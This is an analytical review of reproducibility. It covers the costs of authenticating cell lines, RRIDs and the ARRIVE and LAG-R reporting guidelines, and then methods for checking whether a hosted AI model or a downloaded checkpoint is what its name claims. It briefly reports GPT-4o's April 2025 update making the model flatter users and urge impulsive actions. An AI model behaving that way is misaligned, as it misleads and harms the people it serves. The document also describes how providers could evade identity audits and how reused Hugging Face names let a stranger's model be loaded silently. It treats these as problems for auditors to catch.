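| 0.07% | €100,000 | −77% |

The review's abstract says that testing returns over 3,000% even at the 0.07% risk in the last row. With the review's own costs, however, a laboratory at that risk would lose most of the money it spent on tests, and the break-even risk is 0.3% a year. The review's conclusion puts the saving at about €6 for every €1 spent, but its model implies €33.

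A yearly risk of 10% seems too high for most laboratories. At that rate, 41% of untested lines would become false within five years. The assumed loss is also doubtful. The review defends it as cautious because one study put the average cost of a retracted paper at $392,582, but journals rarely retract papers over a false cell line. The review warns that its return is an illustration and could vary tenfold, but Ralston and Haskayne omit this caveat.

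The review's abstract attributes $28 billion a year in wasted US research to faulty cell stocks, but elsewhere the review gives this figure as the cost of irreproducible research in general. It links 36.1% of that, or about $10 billion, to biological reagents and reference materials, of which cell lines are only a part. Another estimate puts the cost of 9,894 papers that used HEp-2 or Intestine 407, both of which are HeLa, at $990 million, or about $100,000 a paper. That is the amount spent on the research, and some of the results may still be useful as findings about HeLa.

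Testing is probably still worth the money for a laboratory that plans to spend months on a cell line. A €150 test before a €50,000 project pays for itself if it has more than a 0.3% chance of preventing the project from being wasted. But a laboratory can often publish its results even if the cells are misidentified, and much of the loss then falls on those who build on the work. Funders also pay for many of those later studies, so they have a stronger financial reason than any single laboratory to pay for the test and ask to see the result.

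## Research Resource Identifiers and reporting guidelines such as ARRIVE

To check a material, readers need to know what the authors think it is. Papers often leave this unclear by giving a nickname for a mouse or a name that several cell lines share. Journals have tried two remedies that are much less burdensome than requiring test reports. One is the Research Resource Identifier (RRID), a code that links to a record of the material. The other is the reporting guideline, a list of details that a paper should include.

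### How an RRID works

RRIDs started in 2014 as a three-month pilot at a group of neuroscience journals and have continued since, writes Anita Bandrowski, who runs the project, in *A decade of GigaScience* (2022). Each code comes from an organisation that already catalogues that kind of material. Addgene issues them for plasmids (small rings of DNA), and Cellosaurus has issued them for cell lines since 2016.

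CHP-212, the neuroblastoma line in Ralston and Haskayne's contaminated sample, has the code RRID:CVCL_1125. "CVCL" is the prefix for Cellosaurus entries, and 1125 is the number of this one. Authors put the code after the line's name in their methods section. A reader can enter it on the RRID website, which finds the matching record. The main parts of that record, RRID's *CHP-212* (2026), are:

| Field | Entry |
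|---|---|
| Proper citation | RRID:CVCL_1125 |
| Description | Human cancer cell line, male, neuroblastoma |
| Synonyms | CHP 212, CHP212, NB9, NB-9, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia-212 |
| ATCC catalogue number | CRL-2273 |
| Source of the data | Cellosaurus |
| Ratings or validation | None found |
| Alerts | None found |
| Mentions in open-access papers | 11 |

The synonyms are useful because a reader might not guess that NB9 in one paper and CHP-212 in another are the same line.

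### What happens when a line is known to be false

RRID's *CHP-234* (2026), the record for another line from the same hospital, carries a warning. The line supposedly came from a female patient, but its cells have a Y chromosome. The warning includes the line's ICLAC register number and a note that ATCC has discontinued the line. The description at the top of the record still lists "Female" and "Neuroblastoma", so anyone who stops there will miss the problem.

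ICLAC's members decide which lines go on the register, Cellosaurus copies their decisions, and the RRID website copies Cellosaurus. Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*, mention that the website's staff had recently turned the warnings red to make them more obvious.

An author can still miss the warning by copying the RRID from an earlier paper. A bigger weakness is that many authors look up an RRID only because a journal asks for it, after they have finished the experiments. They can then repeat the work with other cells, remove the data or describe the line correctly, but they can't get back the time they spent.

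A lookup also catches only errors that someone has already reported. It would have caught about 60% of the misidentified lines that Souren and colleagues found in manuscripts, or fewer if some warnings appeared after the authors submitted their papers.

### How widely authors use RRIDs

Europe PMC, a free database of research papers, indexes over a million RRIDs in more than 100,000 papers, as Jeffryes, Harrison and colleagues report in *From text to traceability* (2026). Cell Press journals have contributed the most, according to *A million RRIDs have been verified in the scientific literature*. Cell Press requires a table of materials in every paper.

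Few of these RRIDs are for cell lines. In Bandrowski's 2022 count, cell lines had 18,465, about 4% of the total, compared with 305,524 for antibodies. The cell-line RRIDs appeared in 6,848 papers, whereas Babic and colleagues had found cell lines in about 150,000 open-access papers by early 2018.

The million may also include RRIDs that authors never wrote. The company SciCrunch uses machine learning to find materials that authors named without an RRID, and passes its results to Europe PMC. This helps people search the literature, but when software supplies the RRID, the author never sees the warning.

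*Do organisms need an impact factor?* (Piekniewska, Roelandse and colleagues, 2025) reports that of the 5,294 biomedical journals in the PubMed index, more than 1,000 allow RRIDs but only about 100 enforce them. The study examined ten years of papers that used material from five US stock centres. A citation counted as findable if it gave an RRID, a catalogue number or the full official name. For the MMRRC, the mouse network in the 2026 survey, the findable share rose from 59% in 2011–2013 to 88% in 2020–2022. The MMRRC added RRIDs to its ordering pages in 2016 and urged its customers to use them.

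It is hard to know how much RRIDs contributed to that rise, because all five centres joined the scheme, leaving no proper control. The closest to a control was a zebrafish centre that never displayed RRIDs on its website. Its findable share rose from 33% to 75%, which suggests that citation habits were improving anyway.

### Do RRIDs keep false cell lines out of papers?

Babic and colleagues tested whether papers with RRIDs contain fewer problematic cell lines. Of 1,502 cell lines cited by RRID in 634 papers from 2016–2018, 50 (3.3%) were on a list of 810 problematic lines from Cellosaurus. For comparison, they used software to search the methods sections of about two million open-access papers for cell-line names. It found 305,161 names, counting each once per paper, and 26,418 of them (8.7%, though the abstract gives 8.6%) matched the list.

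The true gap may be smaller, because the study identified the two groups of lines in different ways. An RRID points to a single line. In the other papers, the software matched names, ignoring spaces and hyphens, so a genuine line could count as problematic if it shared a name with a false one. When the team counted only exact matches from 2016–2018, the rate in the general literature fell to 5.3%. Compared with that rate, problematic lines were 37% less common among those with RRIDs, while the headline figures gave a 62% reduction. Exact matching misses misspelled names, so the true figure could lie in between. Bandrowski later put the reduction at 66%, which neither comparison supports.

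The team suggests that authors see the warning and act on it. Careful authors might also be more likely both to add RRIDs and to avoid false lines, which would make RRIDs a sign of good practice rather than its cause. The two groups of papers may also have covered different subjects. RRIDs caught on early in neuroscience, while the list of problematic lines consists largely of human cancer cells.

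Babic and colleagues checked whether the journals were responsible. In journals that had published papers with RRIDs, an average of 17.1% of all cell-line papers contained a listed line, slightly more than the 16.1% in the literature as a whole. So these journals were not generally stricter. But this check can't rule out the careful-author explanation, because it compares journals rather than authors in the same journal.

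Authors could also have lowered the rate by omitting a line's RRID after seeing the warning. The study counted only RRIDs that authors had supplied, and excluded several hundred that curators had added for cell lines. If problematic lines were more common among the excluded ones, some of the apparent benefit would come from selective citation.

The lookup probably helps some authors, since the warning is clear and ignoring it would be embarrassing, but the study can't show how many. A journal could find out by asking a random half of its authors for RRIDs and comparing the cell lines in the two sets of published papers, including any lines listed without an RRID. Several of the study's authors worked for SciCrunch, which tracks RRIDs and made the software used to read the papers, so an independent trial would be especially useful.

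Even the 3.3% overstates the harm. The team read how authors had used the 50 listed lines:

- One was a typing error in the RRID, and the authors had used a different, uncontaminated line.
- Thirteen were SH-SY5Y, which is contaminated only in some laboratories. In 11 of these cases the authors had clearly bought it from a stock centre that holds authentic cells.
- Ten were U-87MG, a brain cancer line that came from an unknown patient instead of the recorded one, but probably from the same kind of cancer.
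- Eleven were Hep-G2, a liver cancer line whose recorded cancer type was wrong. Four papers repeated the wrong type, and the other seven used a more general description.
- In about half of the remaining 15, the authors described the cells in a way that fitted their true identity.

Only about ten of the 50, or 0.7% of all the lines with RRIDs, needed a closer look. Nobody read the 26,418 matches in the general literature in the same way, so there is no comparable figure for them.

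### A correct RRID on the wrong cells

An RRID identifies the material that the authors say they used, but it is not a test of that material. If the customer who sent Ralston and Haskayne the contaminated CHP-212 culture had published results from it, the correct citation would have been RRID:CVCL_1125. The record would have shown no alert, because alerts apply to the whole cell line, not to one laboratory's flask. A reader could have ordered authentic CHP-212 from ATCC and failed to repeat the experiment.

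The same limit applies to other materials. *Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research* reports that production lots of an antibody share one RRID even when they vary significantly, and that the RRID initiative does not test antibodies itself. MMRRC mice also have RRIDs, and half of the samples in the 2026 survey did not fully match their names.

An identifier also gives little information about what happened to the animals after purchase. Piekniewska and colleagues contacted 40 authors who had cited animals only by nickname. About half were happy to help, and the rest did not reply or said that the person who knew had left. One author's mice descended from a single set of founders that a neighbouring laboratory had bought more than ten years before the paper came out. The author had received the mice from a colleague and moved them to another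 university. Even with the correct RRID, a reader ordering that strain would get animals separated from the author's by a decade of breeding.

Good papers report the identifier and the test separately. *YAP1 Enhances Mesenchymal-Type Gene Expression in Human Adrenergic-Type Neuroblastoma Cells* gives RRIDs for 12 cell lines and states that two companies authenticated the cells with SNP tests. Readers can use the RRIDs to order the same cells, but the tests are the evidence that the researchers had those cells.

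### What ARRIVE asks for

RRIDs cover only the identity of a material. Animal researchers also have a broader guideline, ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments). The UK's national centre for replacing and reducing animal experiments developed it after a survey of 271 papers. Kilkenny, Browne and colleagues (2010) report in *Improving Bioscience Research Reporting* that only 59% of those papers stated both the aim of the study and the number and characteristics of the animals.

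The first version of the ARRIVE guidelines had 20 items. Researchers following item 8 would report the animals' species, strain, sex, developmental stage and weight, and relevant details such as "the source of animals, international strain nomenclature, genetic modification status" and genotype. Kilkenny and colleagues wrote that the guidelines were "not intended to be mandatory".

Over the next decade more than a thousand journals endorsed ARRIVE, but reporting improved little. Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues (2020), in *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0*, therefore split a revised list of 21 items into an "Essential 10" and a recommended set, so that editors could check the most important items first. Under Item 8, one of the essential items, authors are now asked to report "species, strain and substrain", which should stop them from writing just "C57BL/6". They are also asked for the animals'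 provenance and genotype. The checklist no longer mentions international strain nomenclature, which seems a step backwards given how much a reader can learn from a full strain name.

Neither checklist includes an item on whether anyone verified the strain. According to Teboul and colleagues, *Reporting animal research*, the long explanation that accompanies the 2020 version, recommends describing how researchers validated genetically modified animals. But an author who fills in only the checklist could satisfy item 8 by copying the cage label.

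### The randomised trial at PLOS ONE

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether asking for an ARRIVE checklist improves papers. Their trial, IICARus, included 1,689 manuscripts about live-animal research submitted to *PLOS ONE* between March and June 2015. The journal handled 844 as usual. For the other 845, it emailed the authors to say that review could not go ahead until they completed an ARRIVE checklist giving the page where the manuscript covered each item.

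In practice the journal sent one reminder and then let the manuscript proceed. Nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts. The authors, academic editors and reviewers did not know a trial was under way, so they had no reason to behave differently.

The journal accepted 672 manuscripts, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. (The abstract gives 762, apparently a slip.) Trained assessors who did not know which group each paper was in scored the papers. They divided the 20 ARRIVE items into 38 parts and worked through a list of detailed questions. Two people scored each paper separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

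No paper in either group complied fully. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant parts in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group. Only one of the 38 parts improved significantly:

| Part of ARRIVE | Control | Checklist | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8a: species, strain, sex, developmental stage, weight | 4.7% | 7.8% | No |
| 8b: source, strain nomenclature, genotype and other details | 57.1% | 62.7% | No |
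| 9b: husbandry, such as food, light and temperature | 52.1% | 74.1% | Yes |

A paper that gave everything except the animals' weight could fail 8a, so the low figures do not mean that 95% of papers failed to name the strain. Hair and colleagues chose the trial's size to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, so it was less able to detect small ones. For 8b, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 13, so a modest benefit is possible.

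Reporting of husbandry may have improved because it is easy to fix. An author can ask the animal facility about food and lighting and add a sentence in a few minutes, but may have no one to ask which substrain a mutation came from. The revised guideline puts husbandry, the only part where reporting clearly improved in response to the checklist, in the recommended set rather than the essential one.

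Asking for the checklist also kept accepted papers in the editorial office slightly longer, for a median of nine days compared with six in the control group.

The trial shows that requesting a checklist achieves little if nobody reads it. But Percie du Sert and colleagues cite studies in which shorter checklists, with more follow-up by editors, led to marked improvements. Because those checklists were also shorter, length may matter as well as enforcement. Both explanations fit the experience of the *International Journal of Cancer*, whose staff asked about one thing and read the answers.

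### LAG-R and the case for reporting genetic tests

In 2024 Teboul and colleagues published the Laboratory Animal Genetic Reporting guideline, LAG-R, to cover what ARRIVE leaves out. It has 21 criteria, six for all research animals and 15 more for those with a genetic alteration. The main additions concern breeding and testing:

| Detail | ARRIVE 2.0 checklist | LAG-R |
|---|---|---|
| Strain and substrain | Essential | Essential |
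| Source of the animals | Essential | Essential |
| Breeding scheme | Not mentioned | Essential for rodents |
| RRID | Not mentioned | Recommended |
| How the genetic background was verified | Not mentioned | Recommended |
| DNA sequence used to make the genetic change | Not mentioned | Essential |
| Tests of the altered gene | Not mentioned | Recommended |

The breeding scheme matters partly because it shows where the sex chromosomes came from, which would have exposed the missing cross in the Sox10 strain. Under LAG-R, authors should say whether anyone verified the genetic background, how, and at which generation. For three of the tests on the altered gene, authors who did not run the test should say so. This is a good rule because readers of an ordinary paper can't tell whether the authors skipped a test or forgot to mention it.

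However, LAG-R only recommends reporting these tests and does not require anyone to perform them, so a paper could meet every essential criterion and still misidentify its mice. Teboul and colleagues think it unrealistic to validate the entire genome of every research animal. That is reasonable for whole genomes but less so for genetic background, which a laboratory can check fairly cheaply with a genotyping array.

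In October 2025 Pavlovic, Wells and colleagues urged researchers, editors and funders to adopt LAG-R, in *Better understanding of laboratory animal genetics will improve reproducibility*. As evidence, they cited a small check of recent papers, in which a French mouse institute compared the published descriptions of 27 animal models with its own production records. Nine descriptions had minor inaccuracies, and three had major discrepancies that might prevent others from reproducing the research. For 20 of the 27 models, the paper did not give the sequence of the altered gene.

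Three out of 27 is 11%, but with so few models the underlying rate could be from about 2% to 29%. The models also came from one institute, and the article does not describe how they were chosen. The check compared papers with records and tested no mice, so it would have missed errors in the records. But it found mistakes that an ARRIVE assessor, who sees only the paper, could not have found.

All four people who wrote the 2025 article also helped to write LAG-R, so their support for it is no surprise. They blame the lack of testing partly on funders, who seem reluctant to pay for validation because it does not look innovative. They also note that reviewers often lack the genetic expertise to judge how well a paper describes its animals, and LAG-R includes a checklist to help them. The *PLOS ONE* trial gives little reason to expect much from sending that checklist only to authors. A journal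 would probably gain more by choosing the question about genetic background and having an editor ask for the test result.

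## Whether a hosted AI model is the one its name says

A biologist who doubts a cell line's identity can usually thaw a vial and test it. A researcher who studies an AI model through an endpoint has no model file whose hash they can check, so they have to infer the model's identity from its answers or trust the provider.

### What stands behind the name

The weights are only one part of what produces an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list several others, and a provider can change any of them while keeping the name:

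- the system prompt, which is text that the provider adds before the user's message
- documents that the system looks up while answering
- filters that detect and block misuse
- sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word)
- the hardware, and the software that runs the model on it

Providers also choose the numerical precision of the weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called quantization, makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers.

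It can be very hard to detect that a model has been replaced with its 8-bit version. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by four models from text generated by their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

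Users also can't identify a hosted model by checking whether its answers exactly match those of a known copy. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with random sampling turned off. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of small differences in software and in how graphics chips do arithmetic. Since even a service running the named model would fail an exact comparison, an identity test has to be statistical.

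### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The name stayed the same throughout. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch. The remedies in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* include changes to training and to system prompts, which are separate parts of the configuration.

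Suppose one team had measured how often GPT-4o flattered people in mid-April, and another team had repeated the test on 26 April and found a much higher rate. The second team could not have known whether the first had made a mistake, had measured flattery differently, or had tested another system. Ristea and Mavroudis deal with this by splitting a safety claim in two:

1. Some configuration was tested and had property P.
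2. The name still refers to that configuration.

Ristea and Mavroudis call a name referentially stable if it keeps leading to the same configuration across all the times, places and accounts for which someone wants to rely on a claim. The name "GPT-4o" was not stable across the April update, because anyone who used it afterward to look for the version tested earlier would have reached a different one. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update made earlier evaluations of GPT-4o invalid, but by their own definitions those evaluations could still be correct about the version tested.

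### Up to 223 codes for one name

Developers who need a fixed model can request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of plain gpt-4o. OpenAI has also attached a code called a system fingerprint to each answer, which is supposed to identify the backend configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis used these codes to check whether names are stable. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they sent one prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, in batches of 100. They used the same account and settings every time, with the temperature at zero. That gave 69,600 observations:

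| Model name | Share of answers with the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

So the code can't serve as a stable reference, even for dated snapshots. A researcher who recorded it with a result would probably see a different code on the next request.

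This does not show that the weights changed, because new hardware or serving software could also alter the code. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on. Ristea and Mavroudis counted only the codes and did not compare the accompanying answers.

Plain gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, the one OpenAI's documentation says that name points to. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no codes with any other name. Each code therefore seems to belong to a single snapshot, which suggests that OpenAI may run the same weights on many groups of servers with slightly different setups. A dated model name may thus be like a mouse strain name that doesn't specify the substrain. Users can't confirm this, and they are also losing the code, because OpenAI has marked it as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

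### How a statistical identity test works

Without a reliable code, an auditor can compare the endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a test of this kind that later audits use or compare themselves with:

1. Collect reference samples, by running the published weights and saving several answers to each of a set of prompts.
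2. Send the same prompts to the endpoint, with the same settings.
3. Calculate a distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Assume that both sets come from the same distribution, so that any distance between them is due to chance. This is the null hypothesis.
5. Find out how large a distance chance can produce. One way is to mix the two sets, split them at random and recalculate the distance, perhaps a thousand times.
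6. Choose a false-alarm rate. At 1%, the auditor flags the endpoint only if the real distance is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones.

The distance that Gao and colleagues use is the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from the similarity of two answers, which they measure by counting the positions where both have the same token. The distance is then:

average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the endpoint − 2 × average similarity between the two

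Suppose the only prompt asks for a colour. The reference model answers "blue" 70% of the time and "green" 30%, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two endpoint answers agree with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and a reference answer agrees with an endpoint answer with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the two distributions were the same, the distance would be zero, but a small sample would rarely give exactly zero, so the shuffling step is necessary.

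Gao and colleagues tried the test on altered models at a 5% false-alarm rate. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it detected quantization or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) with a median probability of 77%. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. So an endpoint that passes may still differ from the reference.

The test needs published weights, which closed models such as GPT-4o do not have. For these models, an auditor can instead compare new answers with ones saved earlier from the same endpoint. The comparison can reveal a change, but it can't show that the endpoint was serving the right model to begin with. Anyone who publishes a result about a closed model could make later checks possible by releasing a few hundred saved answers alongside the result.

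### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints in summer 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, and each endpoint was offered as one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Because 16-bit and 32-bit weights are both normal choices, the team flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They flagged eleven: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance would explain fewer than one of these.

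Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. This does not prove Perplexity had swapped the model. Its answers were less varied than they should have been, which a wrong sampling setting could also cause.

Liang co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The team says it did not share the results with any provider before publication, and it released its code and data so others could repeat the audit. The results are also more than two years old and may no longer hold, since a provider can change its setup in an afternoon.

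### Unofficial resellers

The worst results come from services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without the developer's permission, often to people in countries where the developer does not sell it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. The study started from 92 projects that called a language model through an endpoint and had papers at two leading conferences in 2024. Of these, 21 used at least one unofficial service.

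The team tested 24 endpoints, eight models at each of three resellers. It used LLMmap, a tool that sends a few carefully chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. LLMmap identified eleven endpoints (46%) as a different model from the one claimed. For example, two resellers' GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another three endpoints (12.5%) matched the claimed model, but their answers differed unusually much from that model's.

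At least two of the 11 endpoints don't look like fraud. One sold as GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5. A cheating reseller would have little reason to serve a larger, more expensive model than the customer paid for. When the team tested LLMmap on six endpoints it had set up itself, the tool wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. Those honest endpoints served the claimed model unaltered, so the error rate could be higher when a reseller adds a system prompt.

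A match did not guarantee normal behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash from all three resellers matched the right model, yet it scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own endpoint. Under one method of tricking models into answering harmful requests, the average harmfulness score was 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety researcher who had used a reseller would have underestimated the risk.

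### Ninety-two of 96 endpoints as claimed

A much more reassuring figure comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" or "Name a poet". Most models give similar answers, but each also gives some distinctive ones. For example, one model may repeatedly answer "petrichor" where the others answer "lavender".

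Parikh recorded eight answers from each of 94 models to nearly all of 96 such questions. To identify an endpoint, the method estimates how likely each known model is to give the endpoint's answers. If a model gave an answer *n* times in *N* tries, and all the models together gave *V* − 1 different answers to that question, the model's estimated probability of giving that answer is (*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*). For example, if *N* = 8 and *V* = 20, a model that said "petrichor" six times gets 6.1/10 = 0.61, and one that never said it gets 0.1/10 = 0.01. If the endpoint says "petrichor", that answer favours the first model by 61 to 1. Using forty answers combined, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials.

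In October 2026 Parikh tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, and 92 came out as the model they claimed to be. One of the four exceptions was almost certainly a different model. An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4, and in two of three tries it gave its name as Gemma 4. The bills agreed. Each model divides text into tokens in its own way, so the same message costs a different number of tokens on different models:

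| Message | Tokens billed by the endpoint | Gemma 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is today's date? | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Request to quote its instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| What is your name, and who made you? | 24 | 24 | 21 |

The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. The endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter by 20 October.

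The other exceptions are less clear. One endpoint for Kimi K2.5 gave answers like the older Kimi K2's, but other providers' Kimi K2.5 did too once Parikh turned off its step-by-step reasoning, so the difference probably came from that setting. Parikh could not settle the remaining two cases, one of which was Mistral's own endpoint for one of its models.

Parikh's method always picks one of its 94 models, so it would assign an unknown model to its nearest relative among them. It also cannot rule out that a provider has added instructions. Nineteen endpoints charged for more input tokens than other providers of the same model did for the same message, which suggests hidden text or a different message format. The method still matched 15 of those endpoints to the advertised model.

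### Substituting one answer in ten

A provider could also serve the right model most of the time and send a fraction of requests to a cheaper one. This is like a culture with a few foreign cells in it, and the earlier tests are poor at detecting it. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from an 8-bit model into those of the original, the equality test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an endpoint serving only the original.

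Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for this case. It scores each answer by how surprising it would be coming from the claimed model. The surprise of one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave it. The score for a whole answer is:

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider's choice of temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the scores together. The method finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3. The team ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and set the limit at the highest count that honest use was likely to produce. In one setting, the limit was five answers out of 200. If a provider replaced 10% of the answers, about 20 would come from the other model, and six answers with a *z* above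 3 would be enough to flag the provider.

The team made its test cases by mixing real answers from substitute models into answers from the claimed model. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the chance of detection was at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases, with a median of 99%. In the settings where the team compared its test with Gao and colleagues' equality test, the equality test did not detect 10% substitution when it had to tolerate the same range of honest configurations.

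*API-TAIL* almost never detected a substitute that was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary settings, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 real endpoints that the team took to be genuine, but they based that judgment only on advertised details and a short check of the temperature setting. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79–99% of audits, so a failure is not proof of substitution. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models.

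### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Endpoints | What counted as a failure | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31, at commercial providers | Different distribution from Meta's weights | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24, at unofficial resellers | Closest to another known model | 11 (46%) |
| Parikh | 96, on OpenRouter | Closest to another known model | 4 (4%) |
| Parikh | The same 96 | Different distribution from other providers of the same model | 22 (23%) |

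Much of the disagreement comes from what each test counts as a failure. Parikh's two failure rates are based on the same answers from the same endpoints, yet one is more than five times the other. Eighteen endpoints were closest to the right model but still differed from other providers' versions of it. Some of them ran with reasoning on and others with it off. At least two may have failed only because Parikh compared their answers with a set that included those of the false Llama 4 Maverick.

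In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) found a similar pattern in one-word answers from 165 models. The median distance (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.23 between two providers of the same model, and 0.46 between different models. So changing the provider usually matters, but less than changing the model. In ten of 34 pairs of providers, the distance exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. Bruckner says these ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do, but this is an overstatement, because the typical distance between distinct models is the median, 0.46.

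Both figures count endpoints that were closest to the wrong model, so the kind of test does not explain the gap between 46% and 4%. The difference between the two markets probably matters most. Anyone can download an open model and serve it, but a reseller of GPT-5 has to buy every answer from OpenAI and can save money by sending something else. The resellers also hid where their answers came from.

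Which rate matters depends on the reader's purpose. Parikh cites a finding that the equality test rejects honest models 67% of the time when a provider has added a system prompt. These rejections are false alarms for a customer who suspects fraud and wants to know whether the weights are the right ones. But a researcher trying to reproduce a safety result would find them useful warnings, because a hidden instruction could change the behaviour under study as much as different weights would.

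### Hardware attestation

A provider that recognises the auditor's questions could cheat on any of these tests by sending those questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some of the questions secret and changing them regularly, which makes such cheating harder but not impossible.

Hardware attestation avoids the problem by checking the configuration directly. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. At startup the hardware signs a report containing hashes of the software and weights. The report also identifies the key that the sealed area uses to sign each answer. A user can check that an answer came from the configuration in the report without seeing the weights.

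The provider needs recent chips that support this, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, and a system for managing the keys. It also has to publish reference hashes and use open-source serving software, or outsiders won't know what the hashes stand for. Users still have to trust the chip maker, and Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation gives no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation system.

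Speed seems to be a smaller obstacle. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the sealed environment. With 64 requests at once, the sealed environment reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or 3%. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%. The largest models run across many chips, so their slowdown could be different.

A provider could instead prove mathematically that it ran the right computation, which would remove the need to trust the hardware. Producing such proofs has been far too slow for large models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an auditing scheme built on such proofs that is meant to add little overhead for honest providers.

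If a provider's attestation combined the weights, system prompt and software into one hash, the hash would change with every software update, and users would again see many codes for one name, as with OpenAI's codes. Attesting the three separately would be more useful, because a researcher could see which had changed. The original team would also have to save the attestation report at the time of its experiment, because a later report would cover only what the provider was running by then.

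## Verifying the checkpoint and dataset behind a misalignment study

A researcher who can download a model's weights can run tests that are impossible through an endpoint. They can check whether the file is the one its authors published, whether the model behaves as they described, whether it produced the outputs in their paper, and whether it was trained on the dataset they released. Each check needs its own test, because a model can pass any one and fail the others.

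### Is this the published file?

The usual hash function, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same one, so researchers can treat a file as identical to the original team's if the hashes match.

Many papers identify the model they used only by its name. On Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets, a model's name has the form Author/ModelName. Each model is stored in a Git repository, which keeps earlier versions. Software that loads a model by name alone gets the latest version, so an author who uploads a correction changes what later users receive.

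Git also gives each saved version, or commit, an identifier computed from its contents. Ristea and Mavroudis contrast this commit hash with two less reliable labels, branches and tags. A branch is meant to move to newer commits, and people can move or delete a tag even though it is meant to stay on one commit. A commit hash is better than an RRID in one respect, because it is tied to the files themselves rather than to a catalogue entry.

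A model's name can also pass to a different owner. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. If the owner had first transferred a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the model's old name, so programs that use it keep working. Once a stranger registers the deleted account's name and uploads a model with the same title, the redirect stops and those programs load the stranger's file with no error message.

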